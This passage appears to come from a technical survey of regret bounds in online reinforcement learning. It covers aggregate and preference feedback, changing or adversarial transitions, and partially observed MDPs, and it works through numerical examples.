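*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with √K regret. The algorithm keeps a convex region that contains the feature vectors of all policies but is much too large at first. In each episode it picks 2dH target points in the region and tries to build, for each, a mixture of policies whose average features are close to the target. If the data show that no policy can come close, the algorithm cuts away the part of the region around that target and picks new points. The number of cuts is polynomial, so the algorithm never has to list the policies.

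Its regret bound is of order d⁵H^(9/2)√K. With d = 20 and H = 10, this falls below HK only after 10²⁰ episodes, while the older K^(3/4) bound does so after about 6 × 10¹⁵. Kulkarni and colleagues apply their delayed estimates to linear MDPs and get a regret bound of order d³H⁴√K with high probability, which falls below HK after 6 × 10¹³ episodes for the same d and H.

The October algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode, which is known as aggregate feedback. It estimates the loss weights by multiplying this total by a vector that depends only on the chosen target. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a curriculum with many learning activities and a single test score at the end.

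Totals are enough because the learner only has to compare actions. Among episodes that pass through a given state under the same policy, the average loss before that state does not depend on the action taken there. So the average total of the episodes that took action a, minus the average total of all episodes through the state, equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Ito and colleagues show that replacing every loss by this difference shifts the values of all policies by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. In the machine example, running a worn machine at step 1 gives an average total of 0.8 and servicing it gives 0.94, and the learner can compare these totals without knowing what it earned at each step.

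Episode totals are noisier than individual losses because each total includes the randomness of the whole episode. With known transitions, the optimal rate rises from H√(SAK) to H²√(SAK). If episodes have ten steps, reaching the same average regret takes 100 times as many episodes.

### Preferences instead of rewards

A person who can't put a number on a robot's movement or a written answer can often say which of two is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, uses such comparisons. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a version in which the learner plays its own policy and a fixed reference policy in each episode. A perfect judge prefers the learner's trajectory with probability

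σ(R(learner's trajectory) − R(reference trajectory)),

where R is an unknown reward for whole trajectories and σ is a known increasing function. The comparisons reveal only differences in R, so the learner can never find its absolute level. Regret is the probability that the judge prefers the best policy's trajectory to the reference, minus the same probability for the policy played, summed over episodes.

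Preferences can also come from M imperfect sources, such as annotators, experts and automated scoring models, instead of one perfect judge. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the perfect judge's, but over K episodes the differences add up to at most ω. Shi and colleagues prove regret of order √(K/M) + ω and a matching lower bound of order max(√(K/M), ω). With a million episodes and perfect sources, going from one source to 100 lowers √(K/M) from 1,000 to 100. If every source is off by 0.01 in every episode, ω is 10,000 and adding sources barely lowers the bound.

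The term ω does not vanish with more data or more sources, because all the sources can be wrong in the same way. Suppose one of two policies is better by Δ, and every source reports them as equally good. This adds at most Δ per episode to the total error, which is limited to ω, so the sources can keep it up for ω/Δ episodes. During those episodes the learner can only guess which policy is better, so on one of the two possible problems it picks the worse policy at least half the time and incurs regret of about ω/2.

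Pooling all labels as if they were correct can give much higher regret, of order ω√K. For ω = 100 and a million episodes that is 100,000, compared with at most about 1,100 for the bound above. A standard method fits the biased labels, but its confidence set allows only for random noise, so the truth may lie outside the set. Shi and colleagues give less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still very uncertain, since errors in those labels do the most damage.

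The bound has this simple form when the transitions are known. Otherwise it has further terms for learning them, which additional sources are unlikely to reduce much, since they supply more labels but no more trajectories. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) proves a regret bound for a larger, non-linear model class, using an algorithm that, like SSR, explores by adding random noise.

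### One algorithm for fixed and adversarial losses

An algorithm designed for adversarial losses may explore too much when the losses follow a fixed distribution, where regret logarithmic in K is possible. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret of order √K in the adversarial case and polylogarithmic regret in the fixed-distribution case, and it does not require the case to be specified in advance.

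One proof method, self-bounding, starts from a bound that depends on how often the learner takes bad actions. Suppose regret is at most the sum of √(qₖ/k) over all episodes k and all bad combinations of step, state and action, where qₖ is the learner's probability of visiting that combination. The probabilities add up to at most H per episode, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most 2H√(SAK), whatever the losses are. If the losses follow a fixed distribution and each bad action has a gap of Δ, then

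√(qₖ/k) ≤ ½·(Δ·qₖ + 1/(Δk)).

The regret is the sum of Δ·qₖ over all episodes and bad combinations. It is therefore at most half of itself plus about ln K/(2Δ) for each bad combination. Solving for the regret gives a total of at most about ln K/Δ summed over the bad combinations.

For aggregate feedback and known transitions, Ito and colleagues obtain regret of H²√(SAK), up to logarithms, when losses are adversarial, and H² times the sum of ln K/gap when they follow a fixed distribution. They also show that if an adversary corrupts losses from a fixed distribution by a total of C, regret rises from U to at most order U + √(UC).

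For unknown transitions and bandit feedback, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) proves regret bounds of H³S√(AK) for adversarial losses and H⁶S²A(ln K)²/Δmin for fixed losses. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a smallest gap of 1, the second bound falls below the first only after about 3 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The adversarial bound is H^(3/2)√S times the new optimal rate. Li and Tsuchiya name best-of-both-worlds guarantees as a next step for their November method.

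The same algorithm adapts to easy loss sequences, with an adversarial bound that shrinks if the best policy has a small total loss, if the losses stay close to a fixed function, or if they change little from one episode to the next. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) had shown this for known transitions. When the transitions are unknown, the bound gains a term that sums the variance of the next-step value along the learner's path. No algorithm can avoid this term in general, because learning the transitions adds regret even when the losses never change.

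### Objectives that are not expected sums

Some goals depend on how often a policy visits each state and action in a way that no fixed reward can express, such as visiting states as evenly as possible or matching an expert's visit frequencies. In a one-step problem with two actions, the policy with the highest entropy picks each action half the time. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so no reward makes this mixed policy the only optimal one. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study goals of the form F(q), where F is concave and q is the occupancy measure, which gives the policy's visit frequencies. Regret is the sum over episodes of F(q^⋆) − F(qₖ), where q^⋆ is the occupancy measure of the best policy and qₖ is that of the policy played in episode k.

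Concavity turns this back into a problem with changing rewards. A concave function lies below its tangent, so

F(q^⋆) − F(qₖ) ≤ ⟨∇F(qₖ), q^⋆ − qₖ⟩.

The right-hand side is the shortfall in an ordinary problem whose rewards are the entries of the gradient ∇F(qₖ). These rewards change with the learner's policy, and the learner has to estimate its own occupancy measure to compute them. Lin and colleagues' algorithm reuses trajectories from earlier policies and finds a policy within ε of the optimum, apart from an error that depends on the policy class, in a number of episodes that grows like 1/ε². Their results cover linear MDPs. Collecting fresh trajectories for every policy takes a number of episodes that grows like 1/ε⁴, which is 100 times as many at ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors.

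A hospital may care about the outcome that 90% of patients reach or exceed, rather than the average. Quantile objectives like this are harder because a small error in the transition estimates can change a policy's value by a large amount. For example, if a policy gives a total reward of 0 with probability 9% and 10 otherwise, its 10% quantile is 10. If the probability of 0 rises to 11%, the quantile drops to 0.

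Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, plan optimistically with an average of the quantiles just below the target level τ. This average changes smoothly, and their regret is of order e^(τ/ρ) + H²√(SAK), where ρ measures how close any policy comes to such a jump. For the policy above with a 9% risk, ρ is 0.01 and the first term is about 22,000. With a risk of 9.9%, ρ would be 0.001 and the first term about 10⁴³. The stated rate also treats a factor in the confidence radius as constant when it has to grow like √S, so the true dependence on S is probably worse. Some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, because every algorithm has regret of at least order (H/ρ)√(AK) on some problem.

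The theorem assumes an exact planner, but Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that computing a quantile of the total reward exactly is PP-hard, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP, even with two states, one action and known transitions. The total over H steps can take up to 2^H different values, about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps, and the planner may need the probabilities of very many of them. If all rewards are multiples of a common unit such as 0.1, there are only a few hundred possible totals and the calculation is easy.

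## Transitions that change between episodes

In the settings covered so far, the transition probabilities are the same in every episode, even when an adversary chooses the rewards. In practice they can change, for example because a machine ages or an opponent learns, and data from early episodes then no longer reflect the current environment. The guarantees a learner can still achieve depend on how much the transitions change and whether the changes can occur at any step.

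### Slow drift

Suppose every episode starts with a worn machine, and the chance that a service leaves it good falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after 5,000 of 10,000 episodes. The value of servicing at step 1 falls from 0.94 to 0.7, while running is still worth 0.8, so the best policy switches from servicing to running. A learner that averages all its data still estimates the chance at 0.7 in the last episode, which makes servicing look worth 0.82. It therefore keeps servicing and loses 0.1 in each of the last 5,000 episodes. If the change always comes halfway through the run, this loss grows linearly in K.

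Regret against the best fixed policy would miss the loss entirely. Over the whole run servicing averages 0.82 and running 0.8, so the learner played the best fixed policy throughout. Work on drifting environments therefore uses dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode's own environment:

Reg(K) = Σ [Vₖ^⋆(s₁) − Vₖ^πₖ(s₁)], summing over k = 1, …, K,

where both values belong to the environment of episode k.

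If the environment could change completely every episode, no learner could keep this sum small, so the bounds include a measure of the change. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, use a variation budget Δ. This is the sum, over every step and every pair of consecutive episodes, of the largest change in any reward and the largest change in any next-state distribution (the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities). In the machine example Δ is 0.8, because the probability of a good machine falls by 0.4 and that of a worn one rises by 0.4. A gradual decline of the same size over thousands of episodes would give the same Δ.

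A simple remedy is to forget on a schedule. The learner divides the run into epochs of L episodes and starts from scratch in each one. Learning anew costs about √(H³SAL) per epoch, or K√(H³SA/L) over all K/L epochs. Within an epoch, the optimal values can move by up to H times the change during that epoch, and the learner may lose that much in each of its L episodes, which adds up to LHΔ. Short epochs make the first cost large and long epochs the second. The two are equal when L is (HSA)^(1/3)·(K/Δ)^(2/3), and regret is then of order

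H^(4/3)·(SAΔ)^(1/3)·K^(2/3).

Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, restarts a form of Q-learning, and its regret bound has H^(5/3) in place of H^(4/3). The algorithm is not given the amount of drift within an epoch, so its estimates can be too low at every step, and these errors add up over the H steps.

With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and a total change Δ of 1, RestartQ-UCB uses about 46 epochs of 21,500 episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret bound is 2.2 million, compared with 316,000 when nothing changes. This total change is small, since it could come from a single next-state distribution that shifts half of its probability once in the million episodes.

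If Δ grows in proportion to K, the rate K^(2/3)·Δ^(1/3) is linear in K. The lower bound reaches the trivial limit HK when the environment changes by about 1/(HSA) per episode, which is 0.001 in the example. Even in a fixed environment, the worst-case regret over the first HSA episodes is close to the trivial limit, and an environment changing at this rate changes by a total of about 1 over those episodes.

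Instead of restarting, the learner can use a sliding window containing only the most recent W episodes. It then never has to start from nothing, and choosing W involves the same compromise as choosing L. Windows have their own problem, which Cheung and others called the perils of drift. Data from several versions of the environment can combine into an estimated model in which some state looks almost unreachable, although it was easy to reach in each version. Their sliding-window algorithm therefore widens the confidence sets beyond what random noise requires.

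The best epoch length depends on Δ, which a learner rarely knows. Mao and colleagues therefore run an adversarial bandit algorithm on top of the learner to choose the restart frequency. In the example, it would pick one of 11 frequencies for each phase of 10,000 episodes. This adds H^(3/2)·K^(3/4) to the regret, or about a million. Wei and Luo (2021) keep the K^(2/3) rate without knowing Δ by running many copies of a learner at different time scales, but their bound has a factor of H^(7/3), and in the example the bound equals the trivial limit of 10 million.

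Scheduled restarts also discard much information that is still accurate. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested two changes to RestartQ-UCB. A partial restart raises each estimate by the most that the optimal value can have moved, given the variation budget, instead of resetting it to its maximum. An adaptive restart happens only when the learner expects to earn more by restarting than by continuing. The learner records its reward while it was first learning, its best reward since then and its current reward, each over a window of the same length. If these are 200, 900 and 700 and ten windows remain, continuing should earn 7,000 and restarting 200 + 9·900 = 8,300, so it restarts. With two windows left, it would continue.

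In simulations, their modified algorithms had up to 91% lower dynamic regret than RestartQ-UCB. The largest gain came on a version of the combination lock, where rediscovering the reward after a full reset takes a very long time. The adaptive rule has no regret bound, and it can't detect when an action the learner has abandoned becomes the best one, because the learner's own reward stays the same. A scheduled restart would eventually find the improvement.

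### Corruption of a fixed model

In the corruption model, the environment follows a fixed base model except in episodes where an adversary alters it. The total corruption C is the sum of each episode's distance from the base model's transitions, whereas the variation budget sums the changes from one episode to the next. The aged machine has a variation budget of only 0.8, but measured against its original condition, its corruption is 0.8 in each of 5,000 episodes, for a total of 4,000. A fault that appears in ten scattered episodes adds little to either measure.

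Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) summarise the known results in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*. Wei and others (2022) achieved regret of order √K + C against the best policy for the base model, ignoring factors that do not depend on K, and Wu and others (2021) proved a matching lower bound. Tiancheng Jin and others (2023) proved an upper bound of the same form against the best fixed policy for the corrupted environments. If an adversary makes large changes in one episode out of 100, then over a million episodes C is of order 10,000, ten times √K.

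The term C arises for the same reason as the error from biased preference sources. For about C episodes, the adversary can make a good action lead to the same states as a bad one, so the learner can only guess between them in those episodes.

One badly corrupted step is enough to make the bound useless. If an adversary changes the transitions at step 3 in every episode and leaves the other nine steps alone, C can be as large as 2K, because two distributions can differ by up to 2 in the sum of absolute differences. The guarantee is then linear in K. C measures how much the transitions changed but not at which steps, and the algorithms behind these bounds estimate one model and treat every departure from it as error. A learner that knows which step is unreliable can do better.

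### Adversarial transitions at a few steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues study environments in which the transitions are adversarial at Λ steps of each episode and fixed but unknown at the others. Their examples include a communication network with one vulnerable router. The losses may be adversarial at every step.

For fixed transitions, the learner could optimise over occupancy measures, because each policy visits each state-action pair with the same probability in every episode. An adversary who controls a single step can change these probabilities at all later steps. Conditioned occupancy measures separate what the adversary controls from what it does not. A condition c lists the state, the action and the next state at each adversarial step so far. The conditioned measure μₕ(s,a,c) is the probability that the learner follows c and then takes action a in state s at step h, if the adversarial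 transitions listed in c were certain to happen. With ρₖ(c) as the product of the actual probabilities of those transitions in episode k, the ordinary occupancy measure is

qₖ,ₕ(s,a) = Σ μₕ(s,a,c)·ρₖ(c), summing over conditions c.

For a given policy, μ is the same in every episode, and only ρₖ changes.

Suppose a message reaches the router by a certain route with probability 0.6. The router forwards it to line 1 with probability 0.1 in one episode and 0.9 in the next, and on line 1 the policy takes action x half the time. The conditioned measure of x on line 1 is 0.6·0.5 = 0.3 in both episodes. The ordinary occupancy measure also includes the forwarding probability, so it rises from 0.03 to 0.27.

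The product ρₖ(c)·ℓₖ(s,a) can serve as the loss, which turns adversarial transitions into adversarial losses. The learner doesn't need to estimate ρₖ. If x has a loss of 0.5 in the first episode, the learner observes that loss with probability 0.03 and divides it by μ = 0.3. The estimate averages 0.05, which equals ρₖ·ℓₖ = 0.1·0.5. Since μ depends on the unknown transitions at the ordinary steps, the algorithm divides by an upper bound on μ, as UOB-REPS does.

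The resulting regret is of order

H·S^Λ·√(S·A^(Λ+1)·K),

plus terms for learning the ordinary transitions. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the leading term falls below HK after 200,000 episodes if one step is adversarial, 400 million if two are, and 800 billion if three are. The exponent contains Λ and not H, so a much longer episode with one bad step remains manageable. One reason for the factor S^Λ is that μ treats every possible outcome of an adversarial step as certain. Its entries at one step can therefore add up to S^Λ, whereas ordinary occupancy measures add up to 1.

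If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the theorem gives a regret bound of H√(S^(Λ+2)·A^(Λ+1)·K). The learner needs to know which steps are adversarial. If it doesn't, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of steps (45 copies if two of ten steps are adversarial) and choose among them with a bandit algorithm. Each copy learns only from the episodes it plays, and the extra exploration adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret, which Schlisselberg and colleagues suspect is unnecessary.

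### When the best policy needs a memory

These bounds hold against policies that may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. When transitions are fixed, a policy that depends only on the current state and step is already optimal. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a five-episode example in which transitions change and a policy that uses the episode's history does better than any policy that does not.

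Five episodes alternate between two sets of transitions, P₁, P₂, P₁, P₂, P₁, and all start in the circle state. The learner then passes through the star state under P₁ and the circle state under P₂. Either way, it makes its last decision in the circle state, where action 0 avoids the loss under P₁ and action 1 avoids it under P₂. A Markov policy, which depends only on the current state and step, must treat all five last decisions alike. The best one plays action 0 and has an average loss of 2/5. A policy that remembers whether it passed through the star state has a loss of 0, because the earlier state shows which transitions are in force.

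Estimating the average transitions does not help, because they can give the wrong probability of reaching the goal. Suppose a path leads first to a state x and then to the goal. In half of the episodes both transitions are certain, and in the other half neither can happen, so the path succeeds half the time. Under the average transitions, each step has probability 1/2, which gives the path a success probability of only 1/4.

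### Regret when every transition is adversarial

Wang and colleagues avoid estimating transitions. After each episode, their algorithm, AD-FTRL, divides the observed trajectory's total loss by the probability that its policy would choose those actions, with a small constant added to the denominator to limit the variance. Without that constant, the result would be an unbiased estimate of each trajectory's loss weighted by its transition probabilities, because the environment produces likely trajectories more often. The algorithm then picks the history-dependent policy that minimises the estimated total loss plus an entropy term, which keeps the policy from changing too fast.

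An episode can follow (SA)^H different trajectories, and the regret is of order √((SA)^H·K), which is sublinear in K for a fixed H. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* states that sublinear regret is impossible in this setting, but that describes only runs with fewer than about (SA)^H episodes.

The exponential factor comes from a combination lock that gives no feedback before the end. In an ordinary combination lock, the learner sees at once where it went wrong. Schlisselberg and colleagues give a version with two states, one good and one bad at each step, where the learner stays in the good state only as long as it plays the right action. The adversary randomly chooses which state is good at every step of every episode, so the states the learner sees are coin flips, whatever it does.

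The learner gets information only from the final loss, which is 1 with probability 1/2 − ε if the learner played the full combination and with probability 1/2 otherwise. The learner therefore faces a bandit with A^H arms, one for each action sequence, and its regret is at least of order √(A^H·K). Placing a separate lock in each of S/2 pairs of states raises the lower bound to order √(S·A^H·K), which is the optimal rate when the benchmark is the best Markov policy.

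When regret is measured against history-dependent policies, the correct action sequence can depend on the states. Wang and colleagues fix a secret history-dependent policy. In each episode the adversary draws one of the S^H possible state sequences, and the learner sees that sequence as long as it acts as the secret policy would. After a mistake it sees other random states, which it can't distinguish from the drawn sequence. Each of the S^H state sequences then has its own correct action sequence among A^H possibilities, which gives a regret lower bound of √((SA)^H·K)/128 for K above about (SA)^H, matching the upper bound.

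Sequences that begin alike share their first actions, so the combinations are not independent. When S is larger than A, a learner can use this by testing a first action while choosing the later ones at random. This makes the signal A^(H−1) times weaker but lets the learner pool data from all the sequences that begin with that action. If S exceeds A², finding the actions one step at a time in this way reduces regret on these particular problems to about √(A·S^H·K), which is still exponential in H but has a smaller power of A than in the theorem. The method gains nothing when S = A, as in the table below.

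The table uses two states and two actions, with a total loss of at most 1 per episode, and omits constants, logarithms and other powers of H.

| Steps H | (SA)^H | Factor in front of √K | Episodes until average regret is 0.1 | The same with fixed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1,024 | 105 million | 4,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 8,000 |

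At one episode per second, the episodes in the last row of the adversarial case would take about 3.5 million years. Adding five steps to the horizon H multiplies the number of episodes by about 1,000, whereas with fixed transitions the number grows in proportion to H.

### Too many episodes or too much computation

The learner needs exponentially many episodes because it does not see the full transition functions. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that if it sees each episode's complete transition function afterwards, its regret against Markov policies is at most of order √(H³S²AK), even if it sees losses only for the state-action pairs it visited. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, that is about 250√K, compared with 1,450√K for a learner that sees only its own trajectory, and the difference grows exponentially in H.

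When transitions change adversarially between episodes, minimising regret is computationally hard. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues proved in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) that an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret would also solve the problem of learning parities with noise. In that problem, the learner must identify a secret subset of n bits from random n-bit strings, each labelled with whether the number of ones in the subset is odd, but some labels are wrong. The best known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and some cryptographic schemes rely on the problem being hard.

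The proof turns each string into an episode with two parallel rows of states. At step i the learner may change rows if bit i is 1, and otherwise must stay in its row. At the end, the loss is the label in the first row and one minus the label in the second. A policy that changes rows exactly when a bit in the secret subset is 1 ends in the second row if the number of such bits is odd and in the first if it is even, so it has a loss only when the label is wrong. A learner with low regret against this policy therefore predicts the labels almost as well as someone who knows the subset.

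A learner can solve this problem in few episodes. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, and a learner that keeps a weight for each subset has regret of only about √(K·ln 10¹⁵), or 6√K. But it has to update 10¹⁵ weights after every episode.

One variant of AD-FTRL, by contrast, needs little computation per episode but exponentially many episodes. Wang and colleagues describe its update, which changes only the action probabilities along the history just observed and takes about SAH operations per episode.

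The parity problem needs an adversary who presents a new environment in nearly every episode. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the case where the transitions come from a set of G versions, moves are deterministic, and the learner gets full feedback after each episode. Its regret is of order G·H·√K, and it does not need to know the versions in advance. The bound is sublinear in K as long as G grows more slowly than √K, while their hardness proof uses a number of versions proportional to K. It is unknown what an efficient learner can achieve when G grows at a rate between these two.

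## States that are only partly observed

Transitions that never change can be as hard to learn as adversarial ones if the learner cannot see which state it is in. A doctor sees symptoms but not the disease, and a robot's sensors may not distinguish two similar corridors. The standard model is the partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). The state moves from s to s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a), but the learner sees only one of O possible observations. Observation o has probability Zₕ(o|s) in state s. Rewards depend only on the observation, so they give no extra information about the state. The benchmark is the best policy that knows these probabilities but cannot see the state. It may use everything it has observed so far in the episode.

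### Why the tabular bounds no longer apply

Suppose the operator sees only a light, which is green with probability 0.7 if the machine is good and 0.3 if it is worn. After a service, a green light means the machine is good with probability 95%. After the operator runs a good machine, a green light means it is still good with probability 70%. What happens next therefore depends on the history as well as on the current observation and action, so the observations do not have the Markov property.

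A learner can restore the Markov property by treating each history of observations and actions as a state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with H. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call this the curse of history. With two observations and two actions, there are 524,288 possible histories at step 10 and 550 billion at step 20. The tabular regret bound grows with the square root of the number of histories.

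The learner could also replace the history with its belief, the probability of each hidden state given the history. The belief contains everything that matters for future decisions. However, beliefs vary continuously, and a fine grid of them has a size exponential in S. To compute its belief, the learner also needs the transition and observation probabilities, which it is trying to learn.

### A lock with hidden states

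A learner can open the combination lock quickly only because it notices when it enters the dead state. If the dead state looks the same as the right path until the last step, the learner has to try whole combinations. With two actions and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and it tries half of them on average. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a lock of this kind to explain why some POMDPs need a number of episodes exponential in H. Adversarial transitions produce the same lock by changing which state is the good one. Even-Dar and others showed in 2005 that A^H/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in S, O and H, are enough for any POMDP.

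Seeing part of the state may not help. In *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) let the learner look up some components of the state at every step, as a wireless device might probe some of its channels. They prove that the learner still needs about A^(H−1)/ε² episodes in the worst case unless it can look up every component. For example, suppose the state is two random bits, redrawn at every step, that are equal on the right path and different on the wrong one. A learner that can look up only one bit per step sees 0 or 1 with equal probability on either path, so it cannot tell the paths apart.

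### The revealing condition

Liu and colleagues exclude such locks with the weakly revealing condition. Let Zₕ be the matrix of observation probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each state. The condition is that, for some α above 0,

|Zₕx| ≥ α|x| for every step h and every vector x with one entry per state,

where |x| is the length of the vector. If x is the difference between two distributions over hidden states, Zₕx is the difference between the resulting distributions of observations. The condition therefore limits how much the observations can blur differences between states. For the machine's light, α is 0.4, the difference between 0.7 and 0.3. If the light were green 52% of the time for a good machine and 48% for a worn one, α would be 0.04. In the hidden lock it is 0.

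The condition requires more than a different distribution of observations for each state. Suppose the machine can also overheat, and the light is then green half the time. A machine that is equally likely to be good or worn shows green with the same probability as an overheated one. The condition excludes such cases, so it requires at least as many possible observations as states.

When there are fewer possible observations than hidden states, a learner can combine observations from several steps. The m-step version of the condition uses the probabilities of m consecutive observations under each sequence of m−1 actions. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) gives an example in which the learner can choose to measure the hidden state, but measuring may cause harm later. These problems satisfy the two-step condition with α = 1.

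### Optimistic maximum likelihood

A learner that never sees states cannot count transitions. It can still compute how probable its observations are under any candidate model by summing over all sequences of hidden states that could have produced them. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation), starts with all models that satisfy the revealing condition and repeatedly uses these probabilities to decide which models remain plausible.

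1. Among the remaining models, find the one whose best policy has the highest value, and play that policy for one episode.
2. Add the episode's actions and observations to the data.
3. Compute the logarithm of the probability that each model assigns to all the data, and keep the models within β of the highest value.

The margin β is of the order of the number of unknown probabilities, H(S²A + SO), times a logarithm. With two states, two actions, two observations and ten steps, β is 120, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

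In the machine example, a service leaves the machine good with probability 0.9, so the light is green afterwards 66% of the time. A model in which a service works only half the time predicts 50%. Each service lowers that model's log-likelihood by 0.052 on average relative to the true model's, so the learner discards it after about 2,300 services. If the light is instead green 52% of the time when the machine is good and 48% when it is bad, the true model predicts 51.6% and the wrong one still predicts 50%. Discarding the wrong model then takes about 230,000 services. A margin α that is ten times smaller requires a hundred times as much data.

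Because the chosen model is optimistic, the shortfall of an episode is small if that model predicts the policy's observations well. The remaining models predict well under past policies, and the proof has to extend this to new ones. The probability of a sequence of observations can be written as a product of matrices, one per step, which turn the distribution of one observation into that of the next. Each matrix contains an inverse of Zₕ, which recovers the distribution over states from the distribution over observations and can magnify errors by a factor of about 1/α. Because the matrices act linearly, a version of the eluder dimension limits how often the remaining models can predict poorly under a new policy.

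The regret is then of order √K times a polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α. In *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) sharpened this polynomial and proved lower bounds. The table gives their results, without constants and logarithms, for a total reward of at most 1 per episode and O at least SA.

| Steps of observation needed | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
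|---|---|---|
| One | SO√(H³AK)/α | √(HSA√O·K)/α |
| m, at least two | (H³S²OA^m/α²)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) | (HSA^m√O/α²)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) |

For the machine with ten steps, the full one-step bound falls below the trivial limit after about 600,000 episodes if α is 0.4, and after 60 million if it is 0.04. If the operator could see the machine's condition, 40 episodes would be enough. The one-step lower bound also grows like 1/α, so a better algorithm cannot remove this factor. The lower bound stops growing only when α is so small that guessing whole combinations takes fewer episodes.

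The factor √O in the lower bounds comes from a statistical problem called uniformity testing. Distinguishing a uniform distribution over O outcomes from one that differs from it by σ takes about √O/σ² samples, because with fewer samples hardly any outcome occurs twice. Going from 100 to 10,000 possible observations therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by ten.

OMLE's guarantee concerns predictions, so the models it keeps may still have the wrong parameters. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin et al., 2026) gives conditions under which a nearly maximal likelihood also implies nearly correct transition and observation probabilities, apart from the labels of the states. A learner that has recovered the parameters can reuse the model when the rewards change. When there are no more states than observations, the main theorem requires every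 action to preserve differences between states. Servicing the machine does not, because it has the same effect on a good machine and a worn one. Another version of the theorem requires this only of the actions taken together. The paper also covers problems with more states than observations.

### When finding out the state costs reward

If one observation does not give enough information about the state, the learner may have to choose between finding out the state and earning reward. For each h, the multi-step version of OMLE follows the optimistic policy for the first h steps and then acts at random. The random actions help to reveal which state the policy had reached, but they reduce reward, so an algorithm that never stops exploring in this way has linear regret. Stopping this exploration at the best time gives regret of order K^(2/3).

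Chen and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate for a bound that is polynomial in the other quantities. In the simplified two-step version of their hard problem, the learner walks through a tree of visible states, as in the tabular lower bound, and then enters a lock with two hidden states. A single combination of step, leaf and action leads to the lock's good state with probability ε. The learner must then enter an unknown code to stay there and collect the reward. At any step in the lock it can instead take a known inspection action, which produces one observation that depends slightly on the hidden state and ends the episode without reward. The problem satisfies the revealing condition, but no good policy uses the inspection action.

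Suppose the learner needs C/ε² inspections to find the right combination and loses a constant amount of reward on each. If it makes all of these inspections, its regret is about C/ε². If it doesn't, it misses the better combination and loses about εK. With ε = (C/K)^(1/3), both amounts are C^(1/3)K^(2/3).

The learner can also ignore the inspection action and guess codes. Chen and colleagues' full lower bound is therefore the smaller of the K^(2/3) rate and a √K rate with A^(H/2) under the root. Ignoring constants, with 8 states, 8 observations, 3 actions, 28 steps, m = 2 and α = 0.1, the √K rate is smaller only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

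When a single observation reveals the state, the learner gets this information whatever it does, so it loses no extra reward by exploring. Chen and colleagues leave open whether √K regret is also possible when revealing the state takes several steps but every sequence of actions reveals it. Shi and colleagues obtain √K regret for one group of two-step problems, in which the learner always receives noisy information about the components it did not look up. In *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023), by contrast, each episode has a hidden context and the learner gets a noisy hint about it. The hint does not make these problems weakly revealing, and the best possible regret is of order K^(2/3).

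### Algorithms that can be run

OMLE needs few episodes but a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues estimate that a simple implementation takes time exponential in H(S²A + SO), or about 10⁵² operations for the machine with ten steps. Even when the model is known, computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete and thus at least as hard as every problem in NP. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning stays PSPACE-hard even if every state has a positive chance of producing an observation that no other state can produce. An exactly optimal policy must also do well when no such observation occurs.

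Approximate planning is easier. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses a condition very similar to the one-step revealing condition. It replaces lengths with sums of absolute differences and has a margin γ. Under this condition, the last L steps give nearly the same belief as the whole history, so the learner can treat the last L observations and actions as the state and plan in an ordinary MDP.

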